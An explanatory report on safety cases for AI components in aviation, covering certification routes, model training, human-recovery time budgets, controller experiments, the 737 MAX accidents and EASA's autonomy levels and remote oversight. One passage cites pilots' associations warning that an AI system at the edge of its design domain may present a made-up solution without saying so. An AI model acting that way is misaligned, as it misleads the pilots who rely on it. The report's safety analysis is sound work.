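# Safety cases for AI-based systems in aviation when a person may not be able to recover from a failure

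## How aircraft and air navigation services are shown to be safe today

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and military aircraft write them. Civil aviation uses the same reasoning but divides the argument among several organisations. Showing that a system is safe has become harder since manufacturers began to build systems with AI components, whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Examples of these systems include a camera system that spots other aircraft and a tool that recommends a cruising altitude.

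Much of the existing safety reasoning relies on human recovery, in which a pilot, an air traffic controller or a remote operator notices a failure, understands it and restores safety in time. When engineers can rely on recovery, they may require less of the machine, and they call this reduction "credit". Some failures leave no chance of recovery because they unfold in seconds or look just like normal operation. The safety case then cannot claim this credit and has to show that the equipment itself, or a backup for it, is good enough.

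### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety cases grew out of industrial safety law. Before 1974, British rules prescribed precautions for each industry, usually after an accident. The Health and Safety at Work Act of that year instead set goals and let employers decide how to meet them. The Act did not require safety cases, but high-risk industries adopted them to show that they had met its goals. Nuclear licensing had required them since 1965. On 6 July 1988, an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea led to a disaster that killed 167 people. After Lord Cullen's public inquiry, the government made safety cases compulsory offshore in 1992. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the guidance for British military aircraft, keeps Cullen's view that an operator uses a safety case to demonstrate safety to itself as well as to a regulator.

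A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. The top claim is normally that the system is acceptably safe in its stated setting. Evidence comes from observing, analysing, testing or simulating the system. The argument explains why the evidence gives good reason to believe the claim. Tim Kelly of the University of York, whose work the Military Aviation Authority follows, observed that writers often neglect the argument and collect documents without explaining how they support the claim.

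One of the manual's examples concerns the people who fly. Cut down to three lines, it runs:

- Claim: the aircrew are in current practice for the task.
- Argument: before every flight a supervisor compares each person's flying record with a defined minimum, and the squadron has enough aircraft and flying hours for people to stay above it.
- Evidence: the flying orders that set the minimum, the aircraft serviceability records and the results of monthly logbook checks.

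In a full safety case, these lines would sit near the bottom of a tree. The top claim might split into two, that the aircraft is safe to operate and that its crews operate it safely. The second claim splits again into claims about orders, supervision and the competence of crews, and the splitting continues until every branch ends in evidence. Many engineers draw the tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a set of standard shapes for claims, strategies, context and evidence. The manual's own diagram was made in PowerPoint, and the manual places more importance on having operators and maintainers help build the argument, because they know how people really use the system.

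Some of the evidence comes from ongoing activity rather than documents. For example, a logbook supports the claim about current practice only while somebody checks it every month. The safety claim must also state how and where the aircraft will be used, since no one can argue convincingly that an aircraft is safe for every use everywhere. For an AI component, the equivalent is the operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which the component is designed to work.

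Military operators make one owner responsible for the whole safety argument. In commercial aviation, as the Military Aviation Authority points out, the manufacturer makes the argument for the design, the maintenance organisation for the upkeep and the airline for the operation. This division works because airlines fly in a stable and well-understood setting. An AI component makes the division somewhat harder to sustain because the manufacturer chooses the conditions covered by the training data, while the conditions of use depend on the airline and the weather.

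### The aircraft route

Manufacturers of large aeroplanes in Europe must satisfy CS-25, the certification specifications of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applies very similar rules in the United States. Paragraph 25.1309 of CS-25 covers equipment and systems in general. Its central concept is the failure condition, which is the effect of a failure on the aircraft and the people in it, regardless of the cause. Failure conditions with more severe effects must be less likely to occur.

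| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest permitted average frequency per flight hour | Usual assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³, for reference only | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or significantly more work, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margins, a crew too burdened to perform reliably, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ | B |
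| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |

The catastrophic figure came from accident statistics and a round guess. Large aeroplanes had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures had caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators took the resulting rate, one in ten million hours or 10⁻⁷, as the ceiling for a new design. They then assumed that an aeroplane has about a hundred failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and shared the allowance out equally:

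10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each.

At that rate, a given failure condition would cause one such event about every 330 years, on average, in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year (illustrative numbers). No flight test programme could demonstrate a rate this low directly, so manufacturers calculate it from the failure rates of parts and the way the parts connect. Under a second rule, no single failure may have a catastrophic result, however unlikely the failure is.

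The standards body SAE International describes the process manufacturers usually follow in two documents, ARP4754B on the development of aircraft and their systems and ARP4761A on methods of safety assessment. Engineers start from functions, such as slowing the aircraft on the ground, and work out what would happen if each were lost or malfunctioned. They assign each outcome a severity class and choose an arrangement of equipment that can meet the permitted frequency. They then set requirements for individual systems, and for the hardware and software items within them. When the design is complete, they use fault trees and tests to check that it meets the permitted frequencies. They also look for common-cause failures, because two channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours give strong protection together only if no single cause can disable both. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification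 Notice* (2026) added recommendations in June 2026 on parts of the development standard that may need explanation before people can apply them.

The arithmetic suits parts that wear out or break at random, but software does neither. A programming error is present from the day somebody writes it and gives the same wrong result whenever the inputs that trigger it occur. Engineers therefore rely on the rigour of the software's development, which the assurance level sets, instead of assigning the software a failure rate. The standard for airborne software is DO-178C, published by RTCA in the United States and by EUROCAE in Europe as ED-12C. It requires developers to meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D.

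The developer traces system requirements to software requirements, then to more detailed requirements and, from level C upward, to the source code. The developer also links test cases to the requirements. A reviewer can then start from any line of code and find why it exists, or start from a requirement and find the tests that show the code meets it. Code that traces to no requirement must be explained or removed. The developer also measures structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercise. At level C, this is the share of program statements. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself. A gap in coverage points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there.

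The severity classes take the pilots into account. Whether a failure condition is major or hazardous depends largely on how well the crew can still do its work. For example, a wrong airspeed on a display may count as major if the crew will notice it and switch to another source. If the error looks plausible and leads the crew to stall the aircraft, it is catastrophic. The permitted frequency is then 10,000 times lower, and the software behind the display moves from level C to level A.

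EASA's guidance on 25.1309 sets conditions for relying on the crew. The signs of the failure must be recognisable, and the corrective action must not demand exceptional skill or interfere with other safety tasks. The guidance also treats the probability of crew error as impossible to quantify usefully. If the conditions are met, an analyst may set the probability of correct action to one, so the calculation assumes that the crew's recovery never fails. The result therefore depends heavily on the judgement to accept that recovery.

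### The air navigation route

Air navigation services include air traffic control and the services that support it, such as surveillance, radio communication, navigation aids, weather reports and aeronautical data. Unlike an aircraft type, which is certified on a particular date, a control centre changes its equipment and procedures continually. Regulation (EU) 2017/373 therefore requires a safety argument for each change. Before a provider changes its functional system (its people, procedures and equipment), it must notify its authority and assess the change. The authority decides whether to review the argument. If it reviews it, the provider must wait for approval before putting the change into service.

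Providers of air traffic services deal directly with aircraft, so they can trace how a failure could lead to a collision. They must carry out a safety assessment when they change their systems. The provider identifies the hazards that the change introduces, sets safety criteria, analyses the risk and reduces it where it does not yet meet the criteria. It also specifies what it will monitor afterwards. The assessment must produce a complete, documented and valid argument that the criteria are right and that the changed system will meet them and continue to do so. A criterion may be a quantity of risk or another measure related to risk, and the provider can argue by comparison with its existing system.

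A company that supplies radar tracks or weather data cannot trace a failure through to its effect on aircraft, because it does not control how others use its product. Regulation 2017/373 therefore requires such providers to support a narrower claim, through a safety support assessment, that the service will behave as specified, and only as specified, in the specified context. The air traffic services provider that uses the service remains responsible for the risk to aircraft.

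The distinction determines what each organisation must show about an AI component. Suppose a surveillance company replaces its tracking software with a trained model. The company must show that the aircraft positions it delivers still meet the specification for accuracy, delay and continuity. The control centre must work out how a false or missing track would affect traffic, and whether a controller would catch it. If the specification leaves out some rare kind of error that trained models make, each organisation can produce a sound argument for its own part without either argument covering the hazard.

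Ground software has its own assurance levels, defined in standards such as ED-153 and ED-109A. As with aircraft software, the more harm a failure could cause, the stricter the development has to be.

Controllers are by definition part of the functional system, and an older European severity scheme shows that safety depends on them. ESARR 4, a safety requirement that the air traffic organisation Eurocontrol issued in 2001, graded occurrences partly by whether anyone could still recover. Two aircraft at less than half the required separation counted as a major incident if the crew or the controller had the situation under control, and as a serious incident if they did not. The accident class was for outcomes that no independent means of recovery, including crew and controller procedures, could reasonably prevent. Regulation 2017/373 gives providers more freedom in choosing criteria, but the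 assumption that people can recover from a failure persists in daily work, where a controller who loses the radar picture is expected to space aircraft more widely and separate them by reported positions and times.

### How a model is trained

A conventional program and a trained model can do the same job, such as calculating the distance an aircraft needs to stop on a runway. Engineers can write this calculation from physics, using the aircraft's speed, mass and brakes and the state of the runway. In slides from Airbus, Ducoffe (2022) showed how to replace such a reference calculation with a small neural network. A neural network is a function made of many weighted sums arranged in layers, with a nonlinear step between one layer and the next.

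The developer first runs the reference calculation over a large range of cases and records the inputs xᵢ and the resulting distances yᵢ. The next step is to fix the size and layout of the network, f(x; w), where w stands for all its weights. These are adjustable numbers, and at the start they are more or less random. Training means looking for weights that make the network's answers agree with the recorded ones. A common measure of disagreement over N examples is the average squared error:

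L(w) = (1/N) Σ ( f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ )²

The training program works out in which direction each weight would have to move to reduce L, and moves all of them a small step that way:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here ∇L(w) is the slope of the error with respect to the weights, and η is the size of the step. After many thousands of repetitions the error is small and training stops. The developer chose the data, the layout and the measure of error, but the training process set the weights.

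The formula treats an answer 100 metres too long and an answer 100 metres too short as equally bad. For a landing aircraft, the first can cause an unnecessary go-around, but the second can put the aircraft off the end of the runway. Ducoffe equated safety in this case with over-estimation, meaning that the network should never give a shorter distance than the reference calculation. Low average error does not guarantee this, so the developer has to build the requirement into the training or prove it separately.

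For systems now seeking approval, training ends before the aircraft flies. Bas Gouverneur, chief executive of Daedalean, which develops camera-based systems for pilots, told Scerri in an interview that the company trains its model on one set of data, verifies it on a separate set and then locks it before loading it into the avionics. He calls the system deterministic. Periodic updates can improve the model by replacing its weights.

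A locked model is thus repeatable, but it still does not fit the chain from requirement to code. In the conventional braking program, a reviewer can point to the line that deals with a wet runway. In the network, the wet runway is one of several inputs, and it affects the output through nearly all the weights. No individual weight corresponds to a requirement, and a reviewer learns almost nothing from reading them. The code that multiplies and adds the weights is short and easy to trace, but a network that estimated stopping distance badly would use the same code.

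Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describe the problems machine learning poses for traditional development assurance in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The intended behaviour comes from the training data, and no written statement sets out what the system "shall" do in each case. Structural coverage is meaningless because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can score 100%. Slight numerical differences can also arise when developers move a model from the powerful computers used for training to small avionics processors. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that trained models respond consistently to similar inputs rather than behaving randomly, but that their logic comes from correlations in the data. Industry groups that examined the problem in 2020 and 2021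 concluded that traditional development assurance could not give enough confidence on its own. The proposed remedy is learning assurance, the planned activities that show a model was correctly trained on suitable data and will perform on data it has not seen.

### The state of the AI rules

EASA published its first proposal for a general framework for AI in aviation, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the European Union AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers what EASA calls Levels 1 and 2, which are systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September 2026 that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its replies. A second proposal will then apply the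 general framework to the separate fields of aviation.

The second proposal matters more to anyone concerned with a particular aircraft or control centre. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* list the regulations that EASA intends to amend, including Regulation 748/2012 on initial airworthiness and Regulation 2017/373 on air navigation services. Until those amendments exist, neither the aircraft route nor the air navigation route has binding rules specific to AI components. Meanwhile, EASA has been applying its concept papers, which are guidance and not law, to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements that it attaches to an individual design.

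EASA's newest concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, covers more than the proposed rules. It was released on 3 June 2026 and was open for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward; symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge; and Level 3 applications, which use advanced automation. The human user of a Level 3 application may be "either remotely present, or not present during the operation" (EASA, 2026). Human recovery is least certain in these applications, and so far only this draft of non-binding guidance addresses them.

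A technical standard, ED-324/ARP6983, was meant to provide much of the detail. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International has been working on it since 2019, and it would do for machine learning roughly what DO-178C does for software. Jahn (2025), presenting the committee's work to the FAA in August 2025, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting material, including an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, has a target of mid-2027.

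According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first edition of the standard will cover only assurance levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. EASA also intends at first to accept only applications whose AI components stay below level B. Levels C and D normally go with major and minor failure conditions, so an AI component whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic has no agreed path to approval. Whether a failure is that severe often depends on what the crew could do about it. A design that can no longer take credit for human recovery can therefore fall outside the standard.

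The FAA starts from individual applications, and its 2024 Roadmap for AI Safety Assurance gives principles instead of detailed rules. Applicants should use existing safety processes except where these clearly fall short, and responsibility rests with designers, never with the AI. The FAA will first address "learned" models, which are fixed before use, and later address "learning" models, which keep changing in service. It wants early projects to involve low-risk functions and operations, with industry standards to follow as experience grows. An applicant with a new kind of evidence negotiates its acceptance through an issue paper, which records how a project will show compliance on an unusual point.

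Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a disagreement that affects any safety case meant for both Europe and the United States. The FAA worries that the draft standard focuses on the development process and gives too little attention to examining the finished model. The agency expects applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and to show that the deployed system meets them. An American reviewer would therefore want more evidence than a record of careful training, though such a record would support a European safety case well.

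### First certifications

AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, wrote in October 2025 that no safety-critical AI technology had yet been certified for civil aviation. At the time, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal European approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, named runway overrun alerting as the likely first application, followed by traffic detection. In September 2026, EASA (2026) gave Asian and Pacific regulators a summary of its AI work that listed guidance, proposed rules and research, but no approved product.

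In July 2026, EASA approved a runway overrun awareness and alerting system for Embraer's E-Jet E2 airliners, after the Brazilian authority did so earlier that year. The system warns pilots during the approach and after touchdown if the remaining runway looks too short. It appears to use ordinary performance calculation, but the approval could easily be mistaken for the first of a machine-learning system because AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) mentions "predictive algorithms". Asian Aviation's *Embraer E2 jets win EASA certification for ROAAS safety tech* (2026) calls the system "energy-based". Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026) lists the inputs as speed, mass, flap setting, braking capability and runway condition, and adds that the captain still makes the decision.

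None of these accounts mentions a trained model, and an overrun prevention system does not need one. Airbus's system first received EASA certification in 2009, according to Skywise, Airbus's data business, more than a decade before EASA issued any guidance on machine learning. Ducoffe's slides show that Airbus has studied a neural network for the braking calculation, so a future overrun system may well contain one. A safety case should not cite the E2 system as a precedent for approving an AI component unless Embraer or EASA says that the system contains one.

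Daedalean's traffic detection system has a better claim to being first. It uses cameras to find other aircraft and shows them to the pilot. AIN (2025) reported that the FAA and EASA were reviewing versions for aeroplanes and helicopters together, both at level C.

Collins Aerospace has gone furthest in agreeing on a method with the FAA. Its tool recommends a cruising level to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of a much heavier calculation. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins described the network, its operational design domain, its training data and its test results in a white paper, and that the FAA agreed in an approved issue paper how such evidence could satisfy the airworthiness requirements. The agreement settles what Collins has to show but does not approve the product for installation. Collins picked the function because the stakes were low. The FAA did not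 relax its requirements because the network is a small part of a larger system, and the tool has to meet level D in full. The level is no higher because the tool only gives advice and a pilot is always there to reject it.

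## Deciding whether a person could recover from a failure

The reasoning that kept the Collins tool at level D applies to another system only if the person would notice the failure and recover in time. Anyone writing a safety case has to settle this first, because every later requirement depends on it. The answer depends on the failure. A pilot will easily notice a traffic display that goes blank, but may have almost no chance of noticing one that leaves out a single aircraft.

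### Comparing the time needed with the time available

Human recovery has four steps. The person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and then act. Recovery succeeds if the four steps together take less time than remains before the harm occurs:

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) < t(available)

The time available for recovery starts when the failure occurs, even if nobody has noticed it yet. The time needed to act includes the time the aircraft takes to respond. For example, a controller has to radio an instruction, the pilot has to read it back and start the turn or climb, and the aircraft then needs time to move clear of the hazard.

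Suppose that an AI component detects conflicts for a controller. A conflict is a pair of aircraft that will come closer together than the rules allow unless somebody intervenes. The component overlooks one pair 120 seconds before the two aircraft lose separation. The controller needs 40 seconds to notice the pair, 30 to understand that the tool has missed it, 20 to choose an instruction and 60 to get the aircraft apart (all illustrative numbers):

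40 + 30 + 20 + 60 = 150 seconds.

The controller recovers 30 seconds too late. An alert that cut the first step from 40 seconds to 10 would reduce the total to the 120 seconds available, leaving no margin. After a loss of separation, the collision avoidance system that airliners carry may still prevent a collision, but it is a separate protection, and the provider cannot count it as recovery by the controller.

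The time available to recover depends heavily on how the aircraft are moving relative to each other. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 480 knots each close 32 nautical miles in 2 minutes. If one is instead overtaking the other with a speed advantage of 40 knots, closing the same distance takes 48 minutes. If the AI component missed both conflicts, the controller could not recover from the first but would almost certainly recover from the second. The analyst therefore has to use the shortest time that can arise within the operational design domain.

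Average times are also misleading. Suppose that better displays and training reduce the average total to 100 seconds, with a standard deviation of 15 seconds (again illustrative). If the times follow a normal distribution, about 9% of recoveries will still take longer than 120 seconds. Real response times often have a longer tail on the slow side, which would raise that percentage.

### What can prevent recovery

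Many failures of conventional equipment are easy to notice. For example, when a sensor stops sending data or disagrees with a second sensor, the system raises a warning. But when a trained model misjudges an image, its electronics are working normally, so there may be nothing to trigger an alert. The European and international pilots' associations, ECA and IFALPA, warn in their December 2025 position paper *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation* that an AI system at the edge of its operational design domain may stop responding, or may offer a made-up solution without making this clear to the user.

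A plausible wrong output is harder to catch than an absurd one, and the person needs another source of information to check it against. A pilot can compare a recommended cruising level with the flight plan, but in haze has few ways to check a camera system that shows no traffic.

Controllers may also hesitate to overrule a tool they suspect is wrong. *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025), a working paper for the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), describes the legal position as controllers see it. Under IFATCA's policy, a controller is not responsible if an automated system's advice leads to a loss of separation. But a controller who rejects the advice and then loses separation will in practice most likely be blamed, even if using the tool was optional. This gives a controller in doubt a personal reason to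 accept the advice. A safety case that relies on people rejecting bad advice should address this, for example through the provider's written policy on blame.

Skills fade when people no longer use them. In simulated air traffic control, people who are better at detecting conflicts by hand step in faster and more accurately when automation fails, although this skill explains only part of the difference in their performance. The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations wants controllers to take a refresher course at least once a year, covering all the equipment and techniques in current use. The International Civil Aviation Organization's competencies for controllers include detecting that equipment has degraded, assessing the effect, and devising a solution when no procedure exists, but controllers rarely practise any of these while the tool is working well.

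A controller can lose awareness much faster than skill, within a single shift. A controller who solves conflicts by hand builds a mental picture of where each aircraft is going, but one who watches a tool do it may have to build that picture after the failure, which lengthens the second step of the time budget.

There may also be too much traffic for a controller to take over manually. If a tool lets one controller handle 20 aircraft instead of 12 (illustrative numbers), all 20 are still in the sector when the tool fails. IFATCA asks providers to assess whether controllers could intervene after a disruption, with special attention to airspace capacity, traffic complexity and backup systems. The provider can plan to reduce traffic after a failure, but controllers still have to separate the aircraft already in the sector in the meantime.

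Recovery is harder for a remote operator, who sees only what the sensors and data link provide, has to wait for commands to reach the aircraft, and may be supervising several aircraft at once. If the failure also cuts the link, the operator can do nothing. Some operations have no operator, so their safety cases cannot claim human recovery.

### Experiments on people supervising automation

*Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) reports two experiments on how a conflict detection tool affected experienced, fully qualified controllers. The experiments simulated Free Flight, a proposed arrangement in which pilots would share responsibility for separation. When the tool was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. In the second experiment the tool was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict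 without it.

The experiment suggests that controllers are less likely to catch a conflict when the tool misses it than they would be if they worked without the tool, because having it changes how they work. A provider therefore needs evidence from people who were using the tool when it failed, not just data on how often controllers catch conflicts unaided.

Two more recent experiments compared different kinds of help. Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, gave 192 people a simulated air traffic control task. One form of automation highlighted conflicts and near-misses but left the person to resolve the conflicts, while the other resolved conflicts itself. Some participants had one form and some had both, and the automation failed only once. The table compares each group with the people who had only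 the automatic resolver.

| Automation provided | What failed | Missed failures, compared with the resolver alone |
|---|---|---|
| Resolver only | Resolver | Baseline |
| Highlighter and resolver | Resolver only | 8 percentage points fewer |
| Highlighter and resolver | Both | 15 percentage points more |
| Highlighter only | Highlighter | 42 percentage points more |

A working highlighter also helped people detect the resolver's failure 23.6 seconds sooner. This would cut the 150 seconds in the time budget above to 126.4, which is still a few seconds too long.

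The most surprising result, in the last row, is that people missed the highlighter's failure most often. The highlighter had the least authority, because it only drew attention to aircraft and left the rest to the person. Bowden and colleagues suggest that participants relied too much on the highlighting. This case shows that advice is not always easier to recover from than automatic action. The experiment also shows why a second aid helps only if it keeps working when the first one fails. If one cause can disable both, people may do worse than with a single aid.

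In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) studied how people took back a task after automation repeatedly failed. They divided 204 students into two groups of 102. One group used automation that resolved conflicts, and the other used automation that highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. Each student worked through three half-hour scenarios containing 30 conflicts, of which the automation missed six. The display still showed the automation as active during these failures, so students had to find the missed conflicts themselves. An alarm sounded only if aircraft lost separation.

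Students with the highlighter resolved the missed conflicts faster than students with the automatic resolver. This fits an earlier meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at taking over. The highlighter's high miss rate in the other experiment does not necessarily contradict this result, because response time and missed failures are different measures, and students who had seen several failures had probably learned to look for more.

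Every three minutes, the simulation paused and the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement. Students resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when their workload was above their own average or when they were more tired. They were more accurate when their trust was higher than usual, though in an earlier experiment by the same group, higher trust went with slower responses. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that researchers do not yet know which of these states reliably predict performance. Any trial of recovery should still include workload and fatigue, because a failure can happen at the end of a busy shift.

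The 2025 experiments are good evidence that supervision makes recovery harder, but their percentages do not apply to a working control centre. The students had only about an hour of instruction and practice in the simulator, so professional controllers should do better. Other conditions were easier than real work. The automation failed in one conflict out of five, which gave the students good reason to stay alert, and a tool fit for service would fail far less often. The sector typically held eight aircraft at a time, but traffic can be much heavier. The simulation described in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* used a training sector from the French civil aviation school ENAC, with more than fifteen aircraft on average and up to three conflicts at once.

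### The Boeing 737 MAX

In two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the pilots did not recover from a failure that the safety assessment had assumed they would recover from. The aircraft had a conventional flight control function called MCAS, with no AI component, which moved the horizontal stabiliser to lower the nose when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. MCAS used only one such sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed after a false sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar failure on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

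Boeing had classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic. Its engineers assumed that pilots would feel the force on the controls and use the electric trim to oppose it. If the stabiliser kept moving, the pilots would follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser and switch off the electric trim. Boeing checked the classification with pilots in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in September 2019 that the engineers had simulated the stabiliser's movement without simulating the sensor failure that would cause it.

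The pilots in Boeing's tests had a much simpler problem to understand than the crews in the accidents, because the failed sensor fed other systems too. Besides the unwanted stabiliser movement, the crews faced a stall warning that shook the control column and conflicting airspeed and altitude readings. MCAS also stopped when a pilot used the trim switches and could start again five seconds later, so it did not behave like a stabiliser that runs continuously. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals before the first accident.

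Noticing the nose-down movement was not enough for either crew to recover. The Lion Air crew countered it again and again without identifying its cause. The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric trim, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel enough. They later restored electric power to the trim, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The day before the Lion Air accident, another crew, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, had the same fault on the same aircraft. They switched off the electric trim and landed safely. Their flight showed that recovery was possible, but it was not enough to support Boeing's assumption. An assessment that relies on recovery needs evidence that ordinary crews will nearly always manage it.

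The assumption about pilots also affected the design. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the rule that no single failure may have a catastrophic result would have prevented it from relying on one sensor. The Safety Board recommended that manufacturers consider all the alerts and indications a failure produces when they assume that pilots will respond immediately. The same advice applies to an AI component whose output feeds several displays or functions.

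### EASA's levels and remote oversight

EASA sorts AI applications by how much authority people give them. It set out most of this scale in the second issue of its concept paper in 2024, and its September 2026 summary also includes a lower Level 0. The last column of the table below adds what each level implies for recovery.

| Level | What the AI does | How a person might recover |
|---|---|---|
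| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Only by spotting the error somewhere else |
| 1A | Adds to what a person can perceive | By checking the information against another source |
| 1B | Helps a person choose a decision or action | By rejecting the advice |
| 2A | Carries out tasks to help a person reach that person's own goal | By watching and overriding |
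| 2B | Works with a person towards a shared goal, and both can adjust the plan | By watching and overriding, while keeping track of who is doing what |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person safeguarding the operation from a distance | By responding to an alert |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | No recovery by a user |

At Level 1 the person makes every decision and performs every action. At Level 2 the AI can select and carry out actions, but the person has full oversight, can override it at any time and remains accountable for the operation. At Level 3 the AI has full authority. EASA notes that this transfer of authority will require new thinking about who is accountable.

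EASA's levels are a poor guide to whether a person could recover from a given failure. If a Level 1A tool fails to show an aircraft, the pilot may have no sign that anything is wrong, while a remote operator may have half an hour to correct a Level 3A system that slowly drifts off course over an empty ocean. Being accountable also does not help a person notice a failure. The analyst should record the level, since EASA's requirements depend on it, and then work out the time budget for each failure separately.

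Level 3A depends on what EASA's latest draft calls remote oversight. Under this arrangement, the person intervenes only when the system raises an alert, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft. The essay also describes delegated oversight, in which an independent machine monitors the system instead of the person. EASA intends both arrangements to satisfy Article 14 of the European Union AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems.

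Under remote oversight, the first step depends entirely on the alert, because nobody is watching for failures that do not trigger it. The second step is likely to take longer, because the operator may have been doing something else and has to learn what the aircraft is doing before choosing a response. An alert 90 seconds before a collision is of little use to an operator who needs two minutes to understand the situation (illustrative numbers). A safety case for remote oversight therefore needs separate evidence that the alert will catch the failure and that a person with no prior knowledge of the situation can finish the remaining steps in time.

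### Should people keep the decision?

Controllers' and pilots' associations want a person to keep making the decisions. IFATCA's policy is that AI should only support decisions and "shall not replace the decision of the ATCO" (air traffic controller). IFATCA also wants controllers to be able to manage their airspace safely whenever the tools fail. ECA and IFALPA want an AI system to present a pilot with options, explain how it selected them and give a confidence level for each. The pilot would choose an option or none, start any action, and be able to override any automation that used the AI's output.

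ECA and IFALPA mainly argue that people can deal with situations the designers did not foresee. An AI component is reliable, at best, within its operational design domain, and flights sometimes encounter conditions that nobody planned for. The two groups also worry that if it is unclear whether the pilot or the system is responsible for a shared decision, a pilot may act to avoid liability when another action would be safer. They reject "black box" systems whose decisions nobody can trace, and want AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system.

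The associations are also responding to proposals for fewer pilots. EASA commissioned a study of the technical feasibility, human factors and safety of reduced crews, led by the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR. Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* reported that the European Cockpit Association took the final report as a clear sign that single-pilot flying is not ready. The study was more about people than AI, but it is relevant here because a lone pilot has nobody to catch their mistakes or share the work after a failure.

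EASA's draft rules stop at Level 2, and so far the agency has only explored Level 3. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that for now applicants may not use AI components that continue learning in service. In the same article, ECA still warns against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings, given how immature the technology is. This objection applies to Level 2, where the AI may act while a person watches.

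Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expected to approve nothing at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, or at Level 3B before 2050. Approvals may come sooner, since EASA has already published draft rules for Level 2. Developers are also building tools that fit what the pilots want. Ryan describes one by Kairós Aeroespacial that helps a crew compare options and identify uncertainty but leaves the decision to the pilot.

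There is a good argument for approving some functions even when no person could recover from their failure. One example is a system that lands a small aircraft after its only pilot has collapsed. No one on board can correct the system's mistakes, but without it the aircraft would probably crash. A rule that a qualified person must always make the decision would prohibit the system and make the passengers less safe. The argument is weaker for a system that replaces a healthy, capable pilot, because its failures must then be weighed against the problems that pilot would have caught.

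The experiments weaken the associations' case in one respect, because they show that a person with full authority over a task can still miss a failure. Giving a controller the final decision is useful only if the controller has the time, information and practice to make it well. The experiments also count against a careless move to Level 3, since a remote operator who waits for alerts is likely to know even less about the situation. An applicant should be able to seek approval for a function when recovery by a person is not assured, but only with a safety case that gives no credit for such recovery.

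### When a safety case may claim credit

EASA suggests that regulators ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, and adds that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. The time budget makes this question more specific. For each failure, the analyst can assume the worst conditions the operational design domain allows and answer the five questions below.

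| Question | Evidence for a yes | Typical reason for a no |
|---|---|---|
| Will the person notice? | Detection times from trials, and either an alert independent of the AI component or a second source that people routinely check | The wrong output looks normal |
| Will the person understand? | Trials that reproduce every alert and side effect of the failure | Several warnings appear at once |
| Will the person choose the right response? | A short procedure, recent practice, and a policy that protects people who reject the tool's advice | Skills have faded |
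| Will the response work in time? | Slow recoveries in trials, compared with the shortest time available | The aircraft or data link responds too slowly |
| Can the person keep up with other work? | Trials in the heaviest permitted traffic, including with tired participants | The tool allowed more traffic than a person can handle alone |

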